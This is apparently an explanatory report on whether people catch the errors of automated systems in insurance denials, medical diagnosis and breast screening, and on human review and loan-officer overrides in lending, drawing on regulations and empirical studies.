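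People who appeal are probably not typical of everyone who is denied. A doctor's office will focus on strong cases and expensive treatments, so uncontested denials would be wrong less often than contested ones. But sick people may give up on strong cases, and former Cigna employees told reporters that the company knew many patients would pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than appeal. The share of denials appealed varied between Medicare Advantage insurers, from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS.

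KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed. The drop from 80.7% may not be a real decline, because the newer data cover fewer insurers and leave out urgent requests. The insurers also didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so these percentages alone aren't enough to calculate a range for the error rate.

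Appeal rules can also affect the reversal rate. Insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the government's inspector general has suggested that this may make insurers review the first appeal more carefully. Some of the difference between Medicare Advantage's reversal rate and the other two may therefore come from more careful review of appeals rather than from worse denials.

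Measuring the error rate requires reviewing denials that nobody appealed. For a 2022 inspector general's report, physicians and coding experts examined a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure is several years old and may not hold for today's software, but if it had applied in 2024, insurers would have wrongly refused more than 500,000 requests that year. The sample's size leaves an uncertainty of roughly four percentage points either way. The roughly 470,000 appeals of 2024 leave a total range of more than 88 points, because they don't show whether the unappealed denials were correct.

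## Do clinicians catch the errors of diagnostic systems?

In experiments, clinicians correct only some of a diagnostic system's mistakes, and a wrong suggestion can lead them to make errors they would have avoided alone. Yet breast screening programmes that use AI find more cancers than those that don't. These findings are compatible, because a system that is usually right can improve the overall result even if its users seldom notice when it is wrong.

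The dispute over insurers' denials was largely about whether doctors had opened the file. In the studies below, doctors did look at the patient's images or notes, so the results measure how well doctors catch a system's errors when they review the case.

### What US law expects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some diagnostic software as a medical device. Under guidance that the FDA (2026) issued on 29 January, software for clinicians falls outside device regulation only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a clinician's judgment without replacing or directing it. It must also let the clinician "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that the clinician doesn't rely primarily on the software.

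To meet this last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also identify anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may therefore go unregulated, while one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours still counts as a device.

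This test determines which software the FDA regulates, but places no duty on doctors. It covers whether a clinician could check a recommendation and doesn't measure how often clinicians catch wrong ones. The guidance acknowledges automation bias, including failing to act because the software gave no prompt, but it sets no detection rate and says only that some developers may need to run usability tests. Software that reads mammograms is a device because it analyses images, regardless of how well its output is explained.

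California's AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgment when an AI system informs a patient's care. They also may not let AI perform clinical functions that legally require a licence, or use it to direct unlicensed staff in performing them, according to Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*. The governor signed the law on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

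The stricter April version of the bill would have barred clinical decisions based solely on a system's output and required a professional to exercise independent judgment when approving a decision based on that output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). By July, the bill required only reasonable steps so that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgment. A doctor who can overrule the software but never does still has that ability. A hospital that gives its doctors no time to look at the patient's results would find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable steps.

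*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking each result. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease. Under the ban on AI performing licensed functions, whether a California clinic can keep using such a system may depend on which part of the screening requires a licence.

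### Twelve wrong suggestions out of forty

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether radiologists catch the errors of an AI system. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system.

The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating. The last column combines their rates for the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions.

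| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct across all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly. The inexperienced radiologists did worse and the very experienced ones barely did better, partly because all three groups also misrated nearly a fifth of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion.

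The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions (the detection rate) and changed 17.7% of the right ones to wrong ones (the false override rate). At those rates, review reduces errors only if more than 28% of the suggestions are wrong. Few hospitals would buy a system with such a high error rate. Some of the errors would be minor, though, since many differences between BI-RADS categories matter much less than a missed cancer.

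Experience helped most when the suggested rating was too high. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow such suggestions. That mistake would lead to unnecessary follow-up for a healthy woman rather than a missed tumour.

These percentages may not hold in a hospital. The AI system was simulated, and the researchers chose when it would be wrong. Its 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, as Sánchez points out, and no patient's care depended on the radiologists' answers. The main comparison is also between readings with right and wrong suggestions, not between readings with and without help. The fall from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions if the right ones raised the radiologists' scores above their usual level, or if the 12 mammograms were harder than the rest.

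The experiment shows convincingly that even very experienced radiologists can be misled, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The system's frequent mistakes gave them more chances to become suspicious, so they might catch an even smaller share of errors from a system that is nearly always right. But they might also be more careful with real patients.

### False alerts and missing alerts

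In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once without AI and once with it. On some scans, the AI gave false alerts that marked harmless features. The inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false alerts.

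The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both times, so the false alerts had no visible effect on them. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did much worse when given wrong suggestions. The difference may arise because an aneurysm alert marks a spot that an expert can examine, while a BI-RADS rating is an overall judgment with less to check. But each group in the aneurysm study provided only 30 such readings, too few to establish that experts are immune to false alerts.

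Missing alerts seem harder to deal with. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the UK's breast screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

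Findings that the system misses matter more for patients than false alerts, because a false alert draws the reader's attention to the location of the mistake. Without an alert, the reader has to search the whole image after a hint that there is nothing to find. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many errors, so the 32-percentage-point drop is a rough indication at best.

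Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. A second doctor who sees the first doctor's opinion before forming their own could therefore be misled in much the same way.

### Wrong advice from language models

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can suggest a diagnosis and argue for it in fluent prose. The argument could help doctors spot bad reasoning, but it could also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

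In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians trained to use AI still reasoned less accurately when the advice they were offered contained errors. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, and they worked through six written cases with optional advice from a language model. For half of them, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three cases. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

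The doctors in that trial might have made some of the same mistakes without advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions only in a randomly chosen subset.

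When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. Much of the agreement may therefore come from misleading symptoms that produce the same error in both the doctor's diagnosis and the program's. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear from the study how much seeing the suggestions misled the doctors.

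Overall, the doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. However, the doctors working without it weren't allowed to look anything up, so the comparison favored the assistant. The authors' affiliations include the company that makes it.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help doctors recognise bad advice. In the study, 101 US radiologists assessed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning.

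The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI. The researchers concluded that explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their data on wrong diagnoses give this conclusion limited support.

| Format of the advice | Model's own accuracy | How often radiologists' diagnosis matched a wrong one from the model |
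|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first diagnosis | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

Where the table gives a range, the lower figure is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation and the higher one is for those with a wrong explanation. Radiologists who saw the model's full step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. The model was also right more often in the step-by-step format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model's correctness was the same in all formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

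The comparison is fragile because the model, at 80% accuracy, got only four cases wrong in the step-by-step format. The ranked list had the worst result, even though it showed the radiologists four alternatives. A developer could meet the FDA's recommendations with any of these formats, so showing the basis for a recommendation doesn't guarantee that doctors will recognize a bad one.

The most favourable result for oversight comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), which used the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one general cardiologist wrote an assessment alone and another wrote one with help from AMIE, an experimental Google system. Specialists compared the two without knowing which was which, and found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unassisted assessments and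 13.1% of the assisted ones.

The general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (claims AMIE made up) in 6.5% of cases. In one, AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that wasn't in the imaging report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, AMIE wrongly treated two measurements of heart function as contradictory. It did not have the test dates, and the cardiologist corrected the mistake after checking the chart and seeing that the patient had been treated between the tests.

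O'Sullivan and colleagues concluded that cardiologists identify hallucinations "most often", but the trial doesn't establish this because the researchers counted only the hallucinations that the cardiologists themselves reported. Seven reported hallucinations would be 88% of the total if the cardiologists overlooked one, but only half if they overlooked seven. About 14 of the assisted assessments still contained significant errors, and any that came from AMIE would be errors the cardiologist had missed. To calculate a detection rate, someone would have to check all of AMIE's output independently.

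Doctors also reject good advice from language models or fail to use it. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, physicians scored 76% on difficult written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why physicians with access scored lower than the model, but they may have asked the wrong questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression. A person who can reject a system's output may also make the result worse, as the managers who overruled a hiring test did.

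### How two screening programmes divide the work

Breast screening provides evidence from real patients and in much larger numbers. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than 1 woman in 100 has a cancer they can find. Software could help by identifying the scans that most need a second look.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk scans, marks on suspicious areas. They decided whom to recall for further tests.

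The latest results, which Sánchez summarises, include interval cancers, those found between screening rounds after a woman's scan seemed clear. Without them, the results would omit cancers that both the software and the radiologist overlooked.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
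| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Its rate of interval cancers was not significantly lower, but the trial showed that it was not higher by more than the margin set in advance. This is reassuring, because most women in that group had one radiologist read their scans instead of two. Only one radiologist saw the cancers that the software scored too low, so if the radiologist and the software had often missed the same tumours, interval cancers should have increased.

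The benefit may be smaller than the detection rate suggests. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers may have been caught at the next round anyway, and others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

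Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues reported the German study PRAIM in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). It covered about 463,000 women at 12 screening sites, some 261,000 of them with AI support, and kept two readers for every scan. The software labelled more than half of the scans as normal, and the radiologists could see that label but still had to read the scans. If a radiologist judged one of the small group of highly suspicious scans to be clear, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

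The safety net led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found 20 cancers when they disagreed with the software's "normal" label. The AI group's detection rate of 6.7 per 1,000 women amounts to about 1,750 cancers in total, so the safety net contributed to roughly 12% of detections and the radiologists' disagreement with a normal label to about 1%.

Those 20 cancers are the most direct evidence from screening that people catch a system's errors. They don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many cancers both radiologists missed in the scans labelled normal, and the 2025 results did not include interval cancers. The second radiologist might have found some of the 204 cancers without an alert, since alerts appeared when one radiologist had missed something.

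Even so, there is much clearer evidence of the software correcting radiologists than of radiologists correcting the software. In PRAIM, radiologists detected 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women without AI, about one fewer per 1,000 than with it. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, so this comparison is weaker than MASAI's, even after adjusting for differences between the groups.

### Why screening does better than the laboratory

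The laboratory studies measure what happens after the system makes a mistake, while the screening studies measure the result across all patients. Suppose 100 women have a cancer that is visible on a mammogram, the software marks 85 of them, and radiologists find 75% of those 85 without AI and 95% with it. For the other 15, suppose radiologists find 71% without AI and 39% with it, the rates from the eye-tracking study.

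| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 85 cancers that the software marks | 64 | 81 |
| 15 cancers that the software misses | 11 | 6 |
| All 100 | 75 | 87 |

The radiologists miss five cancers they would have found alone but find 17 others they would have missed. A screening trial would report the net gain of 12 as an improvement, even though the radiologists had become much worse at catching the software's mistakes. MASAI's results are therefore compatible with strong automation bias. They show that radiologists and software together can outperform two radiologists, but they don't show that the radiologists are good at overseeing the software.

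Much of the difference arises because cancer is far rarer in real screening than in laboratory tests. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a test set with one cancer for every healthy case, while screening in MASAI's AI group found cancer in about one in 156 women. Researchers need such test sets because a radiologist would otherwise have to read thousands of scans to encounter a few errors. Such tests can show how people respond to an error, but they exaggerate the harm those responses cause in a normal working day.

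Double reading can help if the two readers judge separately. In the eye-tracking study, radiologists missed 29% of the cancers that the software failed to mark when they worked without AI, and 61% when they worked with it. If two readers' errors were independent, both would miss about 8% of these cancers without AI and about 37% with it. The real figures would probably be higher because some tumours are difficult for everyone. A second reader is therefore a much weaker safeguard when given the same misleading hint as the first.

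PRAIM's safety net avoids part of this problem because the alert appears only after the radiologist has reached a conclusion, so it can't influence the first look. The normal label is riskier in this respect, since the radiologist can see it from the start. In Dratsch's experiment, the suggestion came with the mammogram, and the radiologists had no recorded opinion of their own to compare it with.

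Sorting the scans also saves time that a programme can use for difficult ones. The radiologists in MASAI had fewer scans to read, but the trial doesn't show whether they used the time this way. The Spanish family doctors' consultations, by contrast, took 10.7% longer with the AI assistant. They had to consider a changing list of suggestions while talking to the patient, which makes careful checking difficult.

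A radiologist can also check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that part of the image, and a doctor performing a colonoscopy can do the same when software highlights a possible growth. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients when they used such software and 40.4% when they did not. Checking a language model's diagnosis of a complicated illness can take as much reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more with images because its output is easier to check, though no trial has tested this. Access to the image does not ensure that doctors catch errors, since Dratsch's radiologists had the images and still missed some.

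These advantages may weaken over time if doctors lose practice. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those performed without it in the three months after. Different patients or the season could account for some of the decline. If the decline is real, a hospital can't assume that its doctors will catch a system's misses as well in five years as they did at the start.

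Even the most careful doctor cannot detect some failures from a single case. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model by Epic, a medical records company, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, after hospitals had adopted it, found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor could not have learned these error rates from one patient's alert, but a hospital could have calculated them by comparing all the alerts with patients' later diagnoses in its existing records.

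## Which lending decisions need a human, and do loan officers improve on the model?

US law entitles a refused borrower to reasons, and EU law now also gives many consumers the right to have a person review the refusal. The evidence on what that person might add is better in lending than in hiring, because lenders record every payment on the loans they make. In the largest experiment, an algorithm clearly outperformed the human underwriters it replaced. Loan officers have improved on a model's advice mainly when they had information the model lacked, and the average gain was small.

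### Reasons without a reviewer

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in US lending, also requires lenders to explain refusals, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that her score was too low or that she failed to meet its internal standards.

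The reasons can be brief, though. The regulation's official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant. It also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

Suppose a lender refuses a woman because her credit file shows an unpaid debt. If the debt belongs to someone with the same name, the notice tells her what to correct with the credit bureau before she applies again. But if the debt is her own, from a period of illness, and she has since gone back to work, the notice is accurate, and neither the act nor the regulation requires anyone at the lender to listen to her explanation. Federal credit law therefore helps borrowers correct wrong data much more than it helps them challenge a poor prediction. Colorado's new statute may give some borrowers a human review from January 2027.

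### A right to be heard in the EU

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the same woman could demand human intervention only if no human had a meaningful part in the refusal, or if the bank relied so heavily on an outside score that the SCHUFA judgment applied. Article 18 of the European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), grants the right to human intervention without that condition, whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data".

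In that article the European Union defines human intervention. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

Because of the word "involves", the woman can ask for a second look if software helped to assess her, even when a loan officer has read the whole file and honestly decided against her. She doesn't have to prove that the officer's review was a formality.

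The lender may still refuse the loan after a human review. Article 18 doesn't require a different person to carry out the review, and it sets no minimum time for the review or training for the reviewer. The directive excludes mortgages and, in general, loans above €100,000. It protects only consumers, so a shopkeeper who borrows for her business isn't covered.

Under Article 18, a lender that grants a loan after a faulty assessment can't later cancel it for that reason, or change it to the borrower's disadvantage, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. The lender therefore has more reason to look for wrong approvals than for wrong refusals, as a health insurer does.

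EU governments had until 20 November 2025 to adopt national laws, and the rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). In December 2026 the right is only weeks old, too new for evidence on how often lenders reverse their decisions. The right also depends on how each country has written it into law. According to slides by Muller, a German draft bill included the duties on creditworthiness assessments but left the obligation to explain credit decisions unspecified. A lender should check the final national text, because a vague explanation would give the applicant little to dispute.

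### What supervisors ask about overrides

Bank supervisors are interested in overrides because an officer who upgrades a borrower's poor rating may have spotted something the model missed, or may be hiding how risky the loan is.

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation sets rules for overrides, but only at banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Article 172 requires these banks to document when staff may override a model's rating and who is responsible for each override. They must also analyse how the overridden loans performed, including the results of each person responsible. No rule on hiring or medical care described so far requires as much. These requirements are meant to protect the bank's solvency, so they give refused applicants no direct benefit.

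The international Basel standard of 2006, quoted by Tasche (2012) in *Bounds for rating override rates*, already told banks to "identify overrides and separately track their performance". Tasche explains that this is difficult because a single default after an upgrade may be bad luck, so a bank has to judge many overrides together. One test is whether the final ratings separate defaulters from other borrowers at least as well as the model's own ratings did.

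Tasche also proposes a ceiling on how often staff should override a model. Even a sound model rates some future defaulters as safe and some reliable payers as risky. He calls the share of borrowers it misclassifies the natural error rate, which is higher for weaker models. If a bank expects its model to misclassify 10% of borrowers but its experts change 25% of the ratings, either the experts are changing many correct ratings or the model is worse than the bank believed. Both problems call for action. An override rate below 10% is harder to interpret, because the experts may have missed errors or the model may be better than expected.

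Because of the selective labels problem, a bank can't learn whether overrides that end in a refusal were correct. According to Tasche, some banks allow overrides only to lower a rating. Where a lower rating means a refusal, this policy permits only the overrides that the bank can't check, and it never helps applicants whom the model has underrated.

### Two million car-loan applications

The best direct comparison of human and automated underwriting (deciding whether to make a loan and on what terms) comes from a large US car lender that introduced an underwriting algorithm in 2013. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications to human underwriters or the algorithm, with an equal chance of each, and made about 140,000 loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than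 the human underwriters' loans.

Both figures are relative. In a 2021 presentation of the experiment, Jansen and colleagues reported a profit of 26.4% for the human underwriters and 2.7 percentage points more for the algorithm. The algorithm's default rate was 1.6 points lower. This implies roughly 235 defaults per 1,000 loans with human underwriters and 219 with the algorithm, so these were risky borrowers and both methods misjudged many of them.

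The algorithm's profit advantage was larger for borrowers with low credit scores and for loans whose outcome was hard to predict, where one might have expected experience to count most. It was 4.1 points among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest scores, against 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest. People seem to have struggled to weigh many risk factors at once, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly stable.

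The underwriters' incentives made their decisions worse. The lender placed restrictions on high-risk borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win the business could offer a risky borrower an attractive price on a loan just below that limit. Among loans just below the limit, those underwritten by the algorithm were 8 percentage points (38%) less likely to default within three years than those underwritten by humans. A better-designed bonus might have closed part of this gap without an algorithm.

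Some of the extra profit came from higher interest rates. The algorithm's loans carried rates about 0.44 percentage points higher, so a borrower who would have repaid either way was better off with a human underwriter. Defaults also fell, so higher rates can't explain all of the extra profit. But the experiment shows only that the algorithm was better for the lender, which doesn't establish that it made better decisions overall.

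### Giving lenders a slider

In the car-loan experiment, people and software did the same job separately. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) instead tested what happens when people who already use a model get more freedom to depart from it. The 428 lenders in their study were suppliers that let business customers pay for goods later, and all subscribed to a service that scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each.

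In November 2018, half of the lenders got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. The announcement email told them to use it to apply information of their own. Over the next three months, their lending moved further from the recommendations, by 18% more than in the other half. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and they didn't lend more overall.

Customers of the lenders with the slider then paid more promptly, and their credit scores improved more. But the slider reduced credit risk only for very opaque private firms, which had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. It made no detectable difference for other borrowers. Where several lenders competed for the same customer, the slider increased credit risk, although sales orders also rose. Those lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business, in which case their overrides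 were not mistakes.

The study has weaknesses. Three months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board. One of the two outcomes was the later credit score, which the model itself produces. Many lenders in the other half had always been able to depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than with none.

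### Half an hour with the applicant

At a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province, loan officers made the lending decisions until 2020, a model then made them alone, and since mid-2023 officers have made them with a recommendation from the model. The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly chosen officer then talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and decides all four.

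Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the model's recommendation would have earned. On average, the officers increased profit by 0.209% of the sum lent, or about 209 yuan on a loan of 100,000. The effect varied widely between loans, with a standard deviation of 6.164%, and the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of them.

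The officers made more profit than the model, largely by lending more. They approved 27% more credit than the model recommended, at lower interest rates and for longer terms. Dividing average profit by average credit limit gives about 8.1 yuan per 100 yuan of credit for the officers and 9.5 yuan for the model.

Loan officers also approved many people whom the model would have refused, and these account for 61% of the loans in the study. The model's profit on these loans is hypothetical, so Chen and colleagues assumed that the lender would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, with the same likelihood of default. The comparison therefore doesn't count the losses the model would have avoided by refusing borrowers who went on to default. The conclusions about what helps or harms an officer's judgment didn't change when the analysis was restricted to loans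 with little risk of default, and they are more reliable than the estimate of the average gain.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution, as a percentage of the sum lent |
|---|---|
| The officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| The officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 |
| The officer wrote a long comment | +0.37 |
| The officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.00 |
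| The officer was behind colleagues on the number of approvals | −0.70 |
| The borrower also had loans elsewhere | −1.47 |
| The officer asked for information the model had already processed | −0.48 |
| The officer decided just before or after a holiday | −0.38 |
| The officer decided at a peak hour | −0.23 |

The first three rows concern what economists call soft information, which is hard to put into a database. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business, which a bank statement would not have shown. When officer and borrower shared a hometown, the cost of favouritism outweighed any benefit from the officer being better able to judge character. That cost was nearly five times the average gain.

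Chen and colleagues treat the rows on other loans and repeated requests for information as signs of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a model's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. This is their least convincing interpretation, because an officer who asks to see the accounts may distrust the model or may have noticed something odd. Colorado's August draft would have had reviewers look at that kind of primary evidence. The effect of such requests was also no longer statistically significant once the analysis included every factor at once. The penalty for borrowers with other loans remained significant, and it fits the car-loan result that people do worst on complicated files.

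In July 2024 the lender began to judge its officers on defaults as well as on the number of approvals. After that, soft information added more to profit and hometown ties did less harm, but algorithm aversion and fatigue did more harm. Holding officers accountable for bad loans seems to have led them to use what they learned in the interviews, but also to interfere more where the model was probably right.

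### Overriding the right recommendations

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a loan experiment that, unusually, compared people alone, an algorithm alone and the two together. The combination did best. People who judged applications differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more, but this alone did not improve decisions. Disagreement was most useful when the algorithm's output was inconsistent, for example when the factors it highlighted conflicted with each other.

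Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the results worse. Showing them the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often they overrode it, but it made their overrides better. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025), a related study of a large Asian microloan company, likewise found that evaluators did best when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations, and that gender bias also fell.

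These results are more encouraging than those from the radiologists who saw a language model's reasoning and still followed many of its wrong diagnoses. This may be because a loan evaluator can check the stated reasons against a short list of facts, such as income and past repayments.

### When the economy changed overnight

A model learns from past borrowers, so its predictions can fail when conditions change. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) used the start of the Covid-19 pandemic to test whether human underwriters cope with such a shock better than models do.

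At most of the US car lenders in Khoei's data, software approves the clearest cases and sends the doubtful ones to people, so a simple comparison would make the people look worse than they are. Khoei found two lenders, the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, where the chance of an automated decision jumped at certain credit scores. At Nissan it rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers just above and just below that score are very similar, so if their default rates differ sharply, the reason is probably that software decided more of the applications on one side.

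Among loans made before the pandemic, the study found no significant difference in default rates between automated loans and others. Among loans made after it began, automated ones were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months and 14.3 points more likely within 36 months. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models with new data.

The 14.3-point estimate applies only to the roughly 8% of loans whose treatment changed because they crossed a cutoff. Across the whole sample, only 2.7% of loans defaulted within 36 months, so for the estimate to be right, automated loans in that group must have defaulted at more than five times the average rate. That is possible, but the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

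Her second comparison shows a smaller effect. After the pandemic began, defaults within 36 months rose by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at those that also used human underwriters. These lenders may have differed in other ways, but Khoei found no sign that their mix of borrowers had changed. The difference in defaults was largest among borrowers with low credit scores, the group in which the algorithm had its largest advantage over people in the earlier experiment.

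Khoei infers from the loans' terms that human underwriters realised that government support had temporarily inflated credit scores and that some industries were about to lay people off. Compared with automated loans, the loans that underwriters approved became smaller and shorter, and covered less of the car's value. The automated loans also became relatively more expensive, which may itself have pushed some borrowers into default.

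Lenders with human underwriters could have sent them far more of the applications, but the automated share fell by only 2.6 percentage points. Existing underwriters were busy, and new ones take a long time to train. Fully automated lenders had nobody to send the applications to. A lender that wants people to take over when its model fails has to employ and train them beforehand, when they may appear to add very little.

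### Replacing a model and adding to it

*AI-assisted Lending* (2026), a discussion of Chen and colleagues' paper, distinguishes studies that compare AI with people from studies that measure what people add when a lender already uses AI. The two kinds of study can produce different results even for the same loan officer.

Suppose a model misjudges 10 of every 100 applicants and a loan officer working alone misjudges 15. The officer would do worse than the model in a comparison like the car lender's. Suppose she then sees the model's recommendations and interviews each applicant, and the interviews help her find 4 of the model's 10 mistakes. If she changes only those 4 recommendations, 6 mistakes remain, fewer than she or the model makes alone. If she also changes 6 correct recommendations on instinct, there are 12 mistakes, and the lender would do better using the model alone.

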